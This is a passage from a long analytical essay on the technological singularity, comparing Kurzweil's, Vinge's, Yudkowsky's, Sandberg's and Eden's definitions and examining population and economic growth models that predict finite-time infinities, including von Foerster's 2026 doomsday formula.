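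Kurzweil defended slower growth in an exchange with Moravec and Vinge. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), Moravec assumed that each addition to knowledge (W) multiplies the speed of computers (V), so that V = e^W. If a fixed number of people add knowledge at a steady pace, speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers produce the knowledge at a pace proportional to their speed, then W' = e^W and knowledge becomes infinite at a finite date. Moravec thought that V = e^W was probably far too optimistic, but many weaker assumptions also led to infinity. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), he recalled his surprise that just changing an exponent from 1 to 2 turned exponential growth into infinite growth.

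Kurzweil replied that an exponent greater than 1 was hard to justify on theoretical grounds, and he used the internet as an example. When the number of users doubles, the internet's value to each user rises by much less than double. He suggested that this value rises with the logarithm of the number of users, n, which makes the total value n log n. Going from one million users to two million then multiplies the total value by about 2.1, compared with 4 under the better-known formula of n².

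Growth of the n log n kind gives a double exponential, but slightly faster growth can reach infinity in a finite time. Moravec's equation x' = (1 + log x)x always stays finite, while x' = (1 + (log x)²)x reaches infinity after about 1.57 units of time. We can't work out which of these describes knowledge from a rough guess about what the internet is worth to its users. Kurzweil also tentatively ruled out anything faster than a double exponential because infinite information seemed so unlikely, a similar argument to that of Hakenes and Irmen. Sandberg's reply to them, that a model can be accurate for decades before it breaks down, also applies to Kurzweil.

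### How he arrived at 2045

Kurzweil estimates that matching one human brain takes about 10¹⁶ calculations per second, so matching ten billion takes about 10²⁶. He compares this total with the computing power the world buys in a year, which he expected to cost about $1 trillion by 2030.

| | $1,000 buys | $1 trillion buys | Ratio to all human brains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2030s | 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 1 |
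| Mid-2040s | 10²⁶ | 10³⁵ | 1 billion |

Kurzweil set the date of the singularity at 2045, when he expected the machines built that year to be a billion times as powerful as all human brains combined. He expected each year's new machines to match all human brains in the early 2030s, but he thought this would not yet expand human intelligence profoundly enough to count as the singularity.

The ratio of a billion comes from Kurzweil's budget of a trillion dollars, which is a billion times $1,000. The ratio therefore reaches a billion in the year when $1,000 buys as much computing as all human brains perform. In his 2001 essay he had expected that in about 2049. The curve does not change at this point, and on his figures a ratio of a million would have given a date about four years earlier. The research group AI Impacts also questions the threshold in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, asking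 why the machines of the early 2030s would not already cause a profound disruption and suggesting that a billion makes more sense as an upper bound.

The date depends more on the second exponential than on the estimate for the brain. Kurzweil says that an error of several orders of magnitude in the brain estimate would move the date by only a few years, and his curve supports this. A thousandfold error is ten doublings, which take less than seven years at eight months each. The second exponential matters more because a billionfold increase is thirty doublings, and fitting them between the early 2030s and 2045 requires one about every five months. If computing power had kept doubling once a year, as Kurzweil thought it was doing in 2005, the same increase would have taken until about 2062. Even his more generous estimate for the 2030s, a thousand times higher, would put the date in the early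 2050s at that rate.

AI Impacts also notes that Kurzweil counts the machines produced in a year when he should count all the machines in use. This hardly matters when production grows so fast. If it quadruples every year, everything ever built totals only a third more than the latest year's output.

The missing software is a more serious gap. Kurzweil accepts that hardware isn't enough, and he expected researchers to find the software of intelligence by studying the brain. The resolution of brain scans was doubling every year, so he predicted working models of every brain region by the mid-2020s. He also predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which judges must be unable to tell a machine from a person in conversation. AI Impacts objects that he never compares the pace of this work with the pace of hardware. The neuroscientist David Linden argues that data about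 the brain may grow exponentially while insight grows only linearly. The language models of the 2020s learned mainly from text and owe little to brain scans, so even if human-level software arrives when Kurzweil predicted, it may not come from studying the brain as he expected.

### How he differs from Vinge

Kurzweil expects people to become the superhuman minds themselves. He predicted that billions of *nanobots*, robots no bigger than blood cells, would enter the brain's capillaries and add machine intelligence. The machine part would at least double in power each year while the biological part stayed the same, so the machine part would soon do most of a person's thinking. He concludes that future machines "will be human, even if they are not biological".

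Vinge expected the singularity to end the human era. But the intelligence amplification he described also merges people with machines, so he and Kurzweil agree that the change could happen this way. They disagree about who would emerge from it, though much of that disagreement is about how to use the word "human". Vinge doubted that anyone could go through so large a change and remain the same person, whereas Kurzweil counts any intelligence that grows out of human civilisation as human.

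Vinge and Kurzweil also disagree about forecasting. In his 1993 essay, Vinge wrote of "an opaque wall across the future". Kurzweil borrows the image of the event horizon but thinks people can reason past it, as physicists reason about the inside of black holes without having visited one. He defends putting dates on his forecasts by comparing technology to a gas. Nobody can predict the path of one molecule, but physicists can use the laws of thermodynamics to predict the behaviour of the whole gas very reliably. Similarly, he says, nobody can predict which project or company will succeed, but the overall performance of information technology follows a smooth curve.

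The comparison fits the price of computing, which depends on the work of thousands of competing engineers. It fits much less well for nanobots, or for the tabletop factories that Kurzweil expected would make almost any product from cheap raw materials in the 2020s. These are specific projects, and Kurzweil himself said that nobody can forecast those.

In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge listed *The Singularity Is Near* as an example of a soft takeoff, in which the transition takes years and people may argue over when it began and ended. He treated Kurzweil's period as a slower version of the singularity that others expected to be sudden.

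### The dispute over milestones

Kurzweil's broadest evidence for acceleration is a chart of milestones from the origin of life to the World Wide Web. It plots how long ago each milestone happened against the time until the next one, with each step on both axes representing a factor of ten. The points lie close to a straight line. The gap is two billion years between the first life and complex cells, but only fourteen years between the personal computer and the Web.

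Anyone can produce a trend by choosing suitable events, so Kurzweil repeated the exercise with fifteen lists, including those of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The acceleration appeared in all fifteen, and also when he used 28 "canonical milestones" that the physicist Theodore Modis had compiled by grouping similar events from different lists.

Modis drew the opposite conclusion from the same data. According to Sandberg, Modis assumed that a milestone adds more complexity when the next one follows sooner, and found that a single S-curve best fitted the growth of complexity. On this curve, the present is about halfway up, where change is as fast as it will ever be. In a later response, Modis attacked Kurzweil's methods and disputed both the independence of the data and the general assumption that technological growth is accelerating.

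Kurzweil and Modis also disagreed about what happens after progress speeds up. Kurzweil had written that progress was reaching the "knee of the curve", after which it would explode. Modis replied that nothing in nature follows a pure exponential, and that on an S-curve only about a hundredfold growth remains after the knee. Kurzweil usually answers such objections by saying that each method levels off but the next one continues the growth. This doesn't answer Modis, who claims that growth across the whole series of methods also follows an S-curve. The early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, so we can't tell from past data who is right.

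Modis was right to doubt the independence of the data. Two of the fifteen lists were his own, and the other compilers probably relied on many of the same histories. Combining lists removes the quirks of each compiler but keeps any bias they share. People generally know recent history in more detail than remote history, so they tend to list more events from recent times.

This bias alone could produce Kurzweil's straight line. Life began roughly four billion years ago, and the two-billion-year gap before the next milestone was about half the time left before the present. The personal computer appeared about thirty years before Kurzweil's book, and the fourteen-year gap after it was again about half. If every gap is half the remaining time, infinitely many milestones fall just before the year when someone draws the chart. Taken literally, the line shows hyperbolic growth that reached infinity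 in about 2005. If someone had made a similar list in 1900, including the telegraph, telephone and electric light, its milestones might well have converged on 1900.

### What he has kept since 2005

Kurzweil's sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), keeps his two main dates, 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity. In remarks published in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he says that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do", and that by 2045 people will multiply their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with the intelligence they have created. He also still treats the singularity as a period that people can already be in. One of three essays he chose for the fifteenth anniversary of *The Singularity Is Near* is titled "We are entering the singularity".

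In 2005, Kurzweil calculated a somewhat different billionfold gain from the one in these remarks. He compared a year's new hardware with all human brains. If people did not merge with machines, the hardware could reach that figure in 2045 without bringing the change in human life that he used to define the singularity.

Kurzweil's two dates also imply that Vinge's singularity would come before his own. He argued in 2001 that a computer that reaches the human level will necessarily soar past it. If so, superhuman intelligence, which Vinge called the essence of the singularity, should arrive soon after 2029, about fifteen years before Kurzweil's date for the singularity.

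## How many meanings does the word have, and do they conflict?

On Kurzweil's dates, two people who agree on all the facts could announce the singularity at different times, one around 2029 and the other in 2045, because they mean different things by the word. Several writers have tried to clear up this confusion by listing the meanings. Bostrom found three claims in Vinge's version alone, Yudkowsky counted three schools of thought, and Sandberg listed nine meanings. Danaylov (2012), in *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity*, collected sixteen and left the seventeenth for the reader to supply.

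A longer list of meanings may only divide the subject more finely, and Danaylov's list includes people who never used the word, such as Good. It is more useful to ask whether the singularity could happen in one sense but not in another.

### Three claims and three schools

In 1998, Bostrom separated three claims in Vinge's writing about the singularity, concerning superintelligence, unpredictability and very fast progress. Each can be true or false, which gives eight possible futures, and all three are true in only one of them. If engineers learned to build things molecule by molecule before anyone created a superintelligence, Bostrom expected very fast progress but no singularity, because people would still have to solve enormous design problems. He thought a superintelligence might bring about a singularity even without that technology.

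Yudkowsky sorted the field differently in a 2007 essay for the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supports his work. He gave each of three schools a modest "core claim" and a bolder "strong claim".

The Accelerating Change school, to which he assigned Kurzweil, holds that technological progress speeds up further progress, so people who judge by the recent past will expect too little change. Its strong claim is that technology follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so we can predict fairly precisely when future inventions will arrive.

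Human brains have produced all progress so far. Vinge's school, the Event Horizon school, holds that once technology improves on those brains, the future will differ in kind from anything before it. In the strong version, this future is absolutely unpredictable, because predicting a mind requires being at least as smart as it is. Yudkowsky gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves only an equally good player could predict.

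The core claim of the Intelligence Explosion school, in which he placed Good and himself, is that intelligence is the source of technology, so technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. Its strong claim is that the loop works like a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If each improvement triggered an average of 0.9 others, one improvement would lead to a total of ten, including itself, before the process died out. At 1.1, the fiftieth round alone would contain more than a hundred. Someone can therefore accept the core claim without expecting an explosion.

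Yudkowsky argued that the three core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to contradict one another. He didn't explain how the core claims support one another, but faster technical progress brings smarter minds sooner, smarter minds speed up progress, and a world that contains them is likely to be strange.

### A forecast for 2099

Yudkowsky's example was a forecast for 2099 that extends Moore's law. If someone in 2007 expected computing power per dollar to double every two years until then, they would be predicting 46 doublings, or about a 70-trillion-fold increase. If machines overtook people in 2029, minds that did not exist in 2007 would produce the last 35 of those doublings.

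If the strong Intelligence Explosion claim is right, those doublings should come much faster. In the loop Yudkowsky sketched earlier, the first doubling takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before. At that pace, 35 doublings take just under four years, so the forecaster's figure for 2099 is reached in 2033. If the strong Event Horizon claim is right, nobody can say whether the new minds would want more computing power.

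These two objections also contradict each other, because someone who predicts a rapid surge to superintelligence cannot also hold that the future after the first superhuman mind is absolutely unpredictable.

The three schools contradict each other only about what happens after superhuman minds appear. Until then, all three can use the same curves, and Vinge himself relied on hardware trends to estimate when the singularity would occur.

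The strong Event Horizon claim, that the future is "absolutely unpredictable", is also the easiest to weaken. A poor chess player cannot foresee Deep Blue's next move but can predict that she will lose. If the future is only "unpredictable in detail", a forecast of total computing power may still be possible.

The remaining conflict is between smooth curves and an explosion. Kurzweil can reply that his curve already includes feedback. The disagreement is then about how much the feedback loop speeds up when machines replace human engineers, which is an empirical question that evidence could settle rather than a logical contradiction.

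Yudkowsky's schools work better for sorting claims than for sorting people. Danaylov thinks Vinge belongs equally to the Event Horizon and Intelligence Explosion schools, and Vinge's 1993 essay supports him, since it describes both runaway growth in intelligence and a future that humans can't predict.

Yudkowsky also excluded some uses of the word. He mocked a fourth meaning, "Apocalyptism", as the vague impression that some nerds expect something huge to happen. For the rest, he required a school of thought to have premises and conclusions as well as a definition. An old Extropian FAQ failed this test. It defined the singularity as the time when technology develops fastest, just before it slows down, and Yudkowsky asked what followed from that definition.

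### Sandberg's nine meanings

Sandberg was less selective and listed every use he had found in the literature, including the Extropians'. He credited Bostrom with first noticing the main groups of meanings. In the table below, a dagger marks a cell inferred from his descriptions.

| Meaning | What it names | Needs AI? | Needs infinite growth? | Could happen more than once? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
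| Accelerating change: technology grows exponentially or faster | Process† | No | No | Yes† |
| Self-improving technology: better tools speed up the making of better tools | Process† | No | No | Yes† |
| Intelligence explosion: smarter systems make themselves smarter still | Process† | No† | No† | Only if each one stays local† |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Event† | No† | No | No, if it means the first† |
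| Prediction horizon: present knowledge supports no forecast | Limit of knowledge | No | No† | Yes† |
| Phase transition: a shift to a new form of organisation | Event or period† | No | No | Yes |
| Complexity disaster: growing interconnection ends in a crisis | Event† | No | No† | Yes |
| Inflexion point: growth stops speeding up and starts to slow | Event† | No† | No | Once per S-curve† |
| Infinite progress: some rate of progress becomes infinite at a finite date | Event† | No | Yes | Once per quantity† |

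None of the nine meanings strictly requires AI. The intelligence explosion and the emergence of superintelligence come closest, but people with enhanced brains could in principle bring about either. Only one meaning requires infinite growth, and hardly anyone defends it.

The last column bears on whether the singularity is one event. Sandberg's clearest repeatable case is the *metasystem transition*, a kind of phase transition in which separate systems join under a new level of control. Single cells joined into many-celled organisms this way, and animals into societies. Theorists who extend the series to people imagine humanity becoming a superorganism.

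The complexity disaster can also repeat. *Models of a Singularity (extended abstract)* (Sandberg, 2011) describes a model of growing cities in which each innovation overcomes a resource shortage and the next crisis comes sooner. A singularity is unrepeatable by definition only if the word means a first arrival or an infinite quantity. Anyone who uses the word in another sense and calls the singularity unique needs a further argument.

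The sharpest conflict in the table is between accelerating change and the inflexion point. Sandberg models the inflexion point with the logistic equation, X' = r(K − X)X, where X might be the stock of knowledge, K is its ceiling and r sets the pace. Growth is fastest when X is half of K. If K is 100, for example, X grows at a rate of 900r when it is 10, 2,500r when it is 50 and 900r again when it is 90. Two people could therefore give the same year for the singularity, one expecting change to keep speeding up afterwards and the other expecting it to slow down.

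This also answers Yudkowsky's question about the inflexion point. The definition alone has no consequences, but Modis's claim that technology follows such a curve has at least two: as much growth remains as has already taken place, and it will come more and more slowly.

Other meanings fit together. Infinite progress requires accelerating change, and a successful intelligence explosion would produce superintelligence. But accelerating change need not lead to infinite progress, because exponential growth stays finite, and superintelligence need not come from an intelligence explosion, because machines could overtake people by steady improvement. Sandberg complains that writers combine meanings that will probably, but not necessarily, come true together.

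In a passage that Danaylov reproduces, the futurist John Smart explicitly combines three meanings of the word. He expects technology to become independent in its own development, to surpass people in mental complexity, or to improve itself almost instantly by human standards. If only one of these happens at first, he expects the others soon after. If he is wrong about the timing, his single transition would be three separate transitions.

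### Local or global, fast or slow

Even people who agree on one of the nine meanings can imagine very different events. Sandberg adds that a singularity might be local, if one system or a small group suddenly gains great abilities, or global, if the whole economy changes. It might also unfold at the speed of computers, hardware development, human life or history. Nine meanings, two scopes and four speeds give 72 combinations, though some make little sense. For example, an intelligence explosion could mean that one laboratory's system overtakes everyone else in a day, or that the world's machines and researchers improve one another for a century.

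A slow change can also look fast. Sandberg suggests that people notice differences near the human level much more readily than differences far below it. A machine whose intelligence rose at a constant rate might therefore seem to stand still for decades and then pass everybody in what observers would report as a sudden event.

Sandberg mentions uniqueness only as a source of confusion. Some people care most that the singularity resembles a single point in time, others that it has no precedent, and others mean the process itself or the long historical trend behind it. A transition could be unprecedented without resembling a point in time, since it could be as gradual as the change from hunting to farming, which took thousands of years.

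### Is there a common core?

A sceptic could conclude from lists like Sandberg's that the word covers several unrelated theses. In *Singularity Hypotheses*, a 2012 volume of essays with replies from critics, the computer scientist Amnon Eden and his co-authors observed that writers disagreed about the singularity's causes, its timescale and even whether it was an event or a period. They wanted to restate the idea as a coherent conjecture that evidence could refute. They put fifteen questions to their contributors, and the last was whether it is meaningful to speak of multiple singularities, or of one in a single activity such as playing chess or driving a car.

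Their own answer was that "acceleration and discontinuity jointly offer necessary and sufficient conditions" for treating a manuscript as being about a singularity hypothesis. Editors can use this test to decide which manuscripts belong in the book, but it doesn't settle whether a real event would count as the singularity, or whether there could be more than one.

Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, summarized the core of the concept as "Singularity = Acceleration + Discontinuity + Superintelligence". He explained in a footnote that he and his co-authors had left superintelligence out of their earlier definition because they thought it was implied. He applied the formula to "all careful expositions of a technological singularity occurring by the mid-21st century".

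Eden's core excludes several of Sandberg's meanings. Neither an inflexion point nor a complexity disaster needs superintelligence. Machines that overtake people by steady improvement meet two of the three conditions but not acceleration, so their arrival would not be a singularity under Eden's formula. Eden could reply that nobody has built a careful mid-century forecast on such cases, but that defence of his generalisation depends largely on which forecasts count as careful. His core is better understood as a package of claims that many authors make together, much like the three that Bostrom found in Vinge.

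Each part of the package is also broad. Acceleration may concern intelligence, computing per dollar, economic growth or several other quantities. Discontinuity may take a few hours or several decades. Eden uses "discontinuity" for a turning point in history, a horizon that hides the future, and the point at which intelligence tests stop being meaningful. The failure of those tests would not be evidence of a sudden break in history, because an IQ test ranks people against one another and would fail for any mind far outside the human range, even one that took a century to develop.

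Eden calls the singularity "an ambiguous term" and describes two scenarios as competitors in a race. In one, artificial superintelligence becomes one of the greatest threats to human existence, while in the other, people amplify their own intelligence and overcome disease, ageing and hunger. Both satisfy his formula, so people can accept it and still not know whether to hope for a singularity or fear one.

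The formula does make it easier to see where people disagree. The physicist Eric Chaisson, one of the volume's critics, accepts acceleration and superintelligence but rejects discontinuity. He measures the complexity of galaxies, living things and aircraft by the energy that flows through each gram of them per second, and this figure has risen over cosmic history. On that scale, he sees no reason to think the arrival of superintelligence "any more important than the past emergence of increasingly intricate complex systems". Chaisson and Kurzweil could agree on every date and still disagree about how important that arrival would be.

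In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad turns the scheme into a hypothesis specific enough to argue against. He takes three components from the 2012 volume: a quantity, its accelerating growth and a resulting discontinuity. His quantity is the general intelligence of self-improving artificial agents, and he requires its growth to continue until the agents are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people and control humanity's fate.

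"Acceleration" is also ambiguous. Exponential growth accelerates in absolute terms but not in percentage terms. Intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold at 2 per cent a year, but only twenty if it doubled every two years. Thorstad notes that most writers who describe an intelligence explosion mean something faster than exponential growth. Moore's law describes exponential growth, so it does not count as acceleration by that stricter standard.

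Thorstad argues that nobody has given strong enough reasons to expect such growth to last. This supports Eden's hope that people can state a singularity hypothesis clearly and test it. But Thorstad's argument applies only to the version he chose, and he says that weaker economic claims deserve separate consideration. A claim about growth in world output would need different evidence.

An intelligence explosion would probably bring superintelligence, faster change and less reliable forecasts, so the sceptics are wrong to call the theses unrelated. But each thesis does need separate support, as one of Thorstad's examples shows. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of eighteen, and Moore's law continued only because the industry put far more labour and capital into research. Thorstad treats this as evidence against an intelligence explosion, because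 each improvement had become harder to find. Kurzweil can still cite it in support of accelerating change, since the curve held and he had always expected success to attract more resources.

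## Do models of economic and population growth predict a singularity?

Very few people defend infinite progress as a meaning of "singularity", but anyone can calculate a date for it by fitting a curve to past growth and extending the curve until it reaches infinity. Researchers have done this with world population, world output and share prices. Their dates run from 2026 to the late 2070s, and the earliest has now passed.

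### Doomsday on 13 November 2026

The physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois put that date in the title of an article in *Science*. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted this formula to them:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. The formula typically differed from the 24 estimates by about 7 per cent. It divides by zero when t reaches 2026.87, which is 13 November 2026.

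The formula came from an argument about cooperation. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth, because animals compete for food and predators find them more easily. Von Foerster and colleagues suggested that people, who can communicate, form coalitions instead, until the whole population acts like a single player in a game against nature. A larger population is a stronger player, so its percentage growth rate rises with its size. They estimated from data how steeply it rises. In the general equation x' = gx^φ, their fit gives a φ of about 2.01, which is almost exactly hyperbolic growth.

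Von Foerster and his colleagues didn't expect an infinite number of people. They argued that technology would keep everyone fed, and that their great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" instead of starving. The exact day was a joke too. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explained that it was von Foerster's birthday, and that his article gave a margin of five and a half years either way.

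In the table below, the actual figures up to 2000 come from *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population, economic and financial indices* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001), and the latest from *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026).

| Year | Population by the formula | Actual population | Growth rate by the formula, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
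| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3 billion | 1.5% |
| 1974 | 3.5 billion | 4 billion | 1.9% |
| 1987 | 4.7 billion | 5 billion | 2.5% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | just over 6 billion | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | just under 8 billion | 14% |
| Start of 2026 | 205 billion | about 8.3 billion | 114% |

The formula did well for three decades. According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), it was more accurate in the 1970s and 1980s than many demographers' projections. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still above the formula's projection in 1994, about halfway between the article's publication and its predicted doomsday.

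But the population growth rate had peaked much earlier, at 2.1 per cent a year around 1968, when the formula gave only 1.7 per cent. The actual rate has since fallen by about half, while the formula's rate kept rising and passed 2.1 per cent in about 1980. Because the actual population was already larger than the formula predicted, the formula's total did not overtake it until the mid-1990s. In 1990, someone who compared only the totals would have thought the forecast was on course, although growth had started to slow some twenty years earlier.

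Cohen's explanation is that von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. The article had itself recommended having fewer children. It proposed a "peoplo-stat", a thermostat-like control on population, and calculated that holding the population steady meant cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level. The birth rate has since fallen by slightly more than half without any such control. Population is still growing because death rates have also fallen.

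Von Foerster and colleagues also claimed that earlier rulers could have predicted the same doomsday from the population figures of their own time. Charlemagne would have been within 300 years of it, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30. The errors shrink mainly because the date was getting closer, as each is between about an eighth and a quarter of the time then left.

The date also depends heavily on how fast the population is growing when the date is calculated, because the formula sets the number of years left at 0.99 divided by the growth rate. In 1968 the population grew by 2.1 per cent, which gives 47 years and a doomsday in 2015. In 2020 it grew at half that rate, which gives 94 years and a doomsday in about 2114.

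### More people, more ideas

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer offered a more specific reason for hyperbolic growth. In Sandberg's account, Kremer assumes that a larger population contains more talented people who can advance technology, and that they build mostly on existing technology. The percentage growth rate of technology, A, is therefore proportional to the population, L, which gives A' = BLA, where B is a constant.

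Kremer also assumes that people turn any extra output into more children, so that output per person stays at subsistence level. Output is proportional to (AL)^(1−α), where α, between 0 and 1, measures how quickly returns fall as more people share the same land. For output per person to stay fixed, population must grow (1−α)/α times as fast as technology. Combining the two assumptions gives L' = [B(1−α)/α]L², the hyperbolic equation.

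If α is one half, population and technology grow at the same rate. If a million people improve technology by 0.01 per cent a year, their population at first grows at that rate, then faster as it gets larger, and doubles in about 5,000 years. Ten million people improve technology by 0.1 per cent a year and double in 500 years, and a hundred million double in 50. Kremer compared his model with historical estimates and found that the population growth rate had been proportional to population.

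The loop works only if more people produce more ideas and more output produces more people. The second condition stopped holding when birth rates fell in countries that were getting richer, a change called the demographic transition. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) argues that this transition can reconcile the accelerating growth of world output over the past 10,000 years with the steady growth of output per person in the leading economies over the past 150 years.

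According to Sandberg, the systems theorist Francis Heylighen suggests that the loop may continue in another form, because parents now invest more in each of fewer children, who contribute more to technology as adults. If so, technology could keep accelerating after population levels off. The 150 years of steady growth are evidence against this so far, since education expanded enormously over the same period.

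### When machines join the researchers

Machines could restore the missing part of Kremer's loop, because people in a rich society may want more computers even if they don't want more children. In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, published a model of this kind that starts when machines can do research about as well as people.

In Sandberg's version, C is the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines. R is the money people spend on AI each year, and x is the computing power a dollar buys. The community grows as people buy machines, so C' = Rx. A larger community also improves computers faster, so the percentage growth rate of x is AC, where A is a constant. If C and x both start at 1, the equations combine into C' = A(C² − 1)/2 + R. The C² term makes the growth hyperbolic once machines outnumber people.

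If computing power per dollar initially doubles every four years, A is about 0.173. When R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community, and C becomes infinite after about 4.5 years. This takes about 11.0 years when R is 0.1 and 21.4 years when R is 0.01. Sandberg gives slightly longer times of 4.62, 11.11 and 21.51 years, but these don't match his equation. Cutting spending to a hundredth makes the wait less than five times as long.

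Most of the growth comes at the end. When R is 0.01, the community is 29 per cent larger after ten years and more than eight times its original size after twenty. It becomes infinite less than a year and a half later.

Solomonoff assumes that twice as many researchers halve the time it takes to double computing power. The eighteenfold fall in semiconductor research productivity that Thorstad cites contradicts this. If chip performance doubled every two years between 1971 and 2014, each doubling took about 14 per cent more research effort than the one before. Adding this rising difficulty to Solomonoff's model only delays the infinity, because each doubling of computing power also doubles the number of machine researchers that a year's budget buys, which outweighs a 14 per cent rise in difficulty. The infinity disappears only if the difficulty also doubles each time.

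The model is weaker where it assumes that machines can replace people in every part of the work. If some of the research still needs people, or experiments that take a fixed time, doubling the number of machines will not double its pace. Sandberg also warns that the model describes one technical community, not technology as a whole.

### Later attempts to find a date

Johansen and Sornette repeated von Foerster's exercise with more data. They used population and world output from the year 0 to 1998, and share prices that included a version of the Dow Jones index extended back to 1790. The growth rate had risen over time in all of these, so they rejected exponential growth and fitted curves proportional to (T − t)^z, where T is the date of the singularity. The curve reaches infinity at T if z is negative.

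Many values of T fitted the data almost equally well, so they first chose dates between 2030 and 2060 by hand and checked how closely the data followed the curve for each. When they used a computer to find the best T for population, the result was 2078. They then added waves that become more frequent as T approaches, a pattern physicists have found in materials about to break. This cut the average error to about a quarter of its previous value and moved the best date to 2056, with 2079 second.

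To test this result, they removed up to three points from either end of the population data and refitted the curve. They derived their main estimate, 2052 plus or minus 10 years, from these trials. The margin covers changes in the data but not the choice of curve, although removing just the waves from the curve moves the date by more than twenty years. It also leaves out the trial that used only data up to 1970, which gave a clearly different answer.

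Population growth had already been slowing for thirty years when they wrote, and they took this as a sign that the transition had begun. A spinning coin wobbles faster and faster as it settles, but air resistance and friction stop it before the wobble becomes infinitely fast. They argued that real limits smooth out the approach to a singularity in the same way. This could be true, but their claim is hard to test because they count both the earlier acceleration and the later slowdown as evidence for it.

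In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, David Roodman (2020) used estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019, measured in 1990 dollars. The estimates rise from $1.6 billion (four million people living on $400 a year each) to $73.6 trillion. In his model, growth can speed up as output rises. He added random shocks to allow for accidents of history, so each run turns out differently. In one run the economy explodes by 3000 BCE, and in others it still has not exploded by the year 5000.

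When Roodman started the model from the actual output of 2019, output became infinite by 2047 in half of the simulations. He gives a 95 per cent range of 16 years either way. He had hoped that randomness would make infinity only one possibility among several, but the chance of never reaching it in the model was one in 10⁶⁹.

These figures assume that the model has the right form, but Roodman found signs that it doesn't. He fitted the model to the data before each date and compared its forecasts with what happened next. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90 per cent of the simulated histories, so the model underestimates growth during the industrial revolution. Since 1990, growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts.

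On the smooth curve that Roodman draws towards 2047, output should have been growing by more than 6 per cent a year in 2019, but it had doubled since 2000, an average of less than 4 per cent a year. The curve also puts output at about $130 trillion in 2026, two-thirds more than it gives for 2019, and no such boom has taken place.

### Rising growth rates or infinite output

In a 2017 paper on AI and economic growth, the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones distinguish two kinds of growth explosion. In one, the growth rate rises without limit, but output is finite at every date. In the other, output becomes infinite at a particular date.

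Small changes to the same economy can produce either kind. Suppose machines do all the work, but technology improves by a fixed 2 per cent a year. People reinvest a constant share of output in more machines, and better technology makes each machine more productive. If the stock of machines grows by 3 per cent a year at first, it will grow by 6 per cent a year after 35 years and 12 per cent after 70. The growth rate rises without limit, but output never becomes infinite. Output follows the same kind of curve as Kurzweil's double exponential.

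Now suppose machines also do the research, so that twice as many machines make new discoveries twice as fast. More machines then improve technology, and better technology produces more machines. Output becomes infinite at a finite date, even if old discoveries don't help make new ones.

The timing of reinvestment can make the same difference. Roodman describes an economy with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, producing one unit of output per year. Over a generation, people invest enough to add one unit to each input, doubling each. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and better technology doubles it again, to 4. In the next generation each input gains 4 units and rises from 2 to 6, so output rises to 36. After one more generation it is 1,764. Output grows faster each generation but is always finite.

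If people in this economy reinvested continuously instead of once per generation, output would be infinite at the end of the first generation. Real inventions take time to spread, which Roodman thinks is one reason actual output cannot become infinite, but such delays don't prevent it from becoming enormous.

This weakens the link between explosive growth and a single date. If growth rates just keep rising, people may live through an extraordinary transformation even though no point on the growth curve is special. To date it, they would have to choose a threshold, such as the 30 per cent annual growth in world output that Davidson uses to define "explosive growth".

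### Does the infinity discredit the model?

The economist Robert Solow mocked models that reach infinity at a finite date. He said that a quantity passing any limit eventually is different from it passing every limit "before Christmas". His own growth model, which economists still teach, avoids this by assuming that technology improves at a steady rate whatever happens in the rest of the economy.

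Roodman objects that Solow in effect built steady growth into his model. Richer societies spend more on research, and when Roodman let the economy affect technology in a model like Solow's, explosive growth became the normal result. Steady growth also fits the distant past badly. If the world economy had always grown at 3 per cent a year, it would have been as small in about 1660 as Roodman's estimate for 10,000 BCE. That is impossible, and economists who reject a model because it predicts an impossible future should find it equally troubling.

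Von Foerster's formula also fails when extended into the distant past. It dates the first human to about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. He and his colleagues reported this themselves and explained that the formula assumes people can communicate, which becomes less plausible further back in time. They treated the formula as a description of the last two thousand years, a period it fit well.

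Johansen and Sornette defend predictions of future infinities much as Sandberg does. They call singularities "mathematical idealisations" that do not occur in reality but "foreshadow an important transition".

The equation doesn't show what will cause the transition, and the result depends on the cause. Roodman added natural resources to one of his models and let economic activity use them up. Output accelerated much as before, but the boom exhausted the resources and the economy collapsed. He also mentions that AI could open up new kinds of production and people might change their behaviour if they foresee trouble. These possibilities would lead to very different futures, but all are compatible with the same record of accelerating growth.

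World population is the only case in which the predicted date has passed, so we can check the defence against what happened. The defence is partly right, because a factor that the formula left out did intervene and population stopped following the curve. But growth began to slow nearly sixty years before the date, and the change was gradual and moved the world away from explosive growth. Someone who expected a great transition around 2026 would have been wrong about both the decade and the kind of change.

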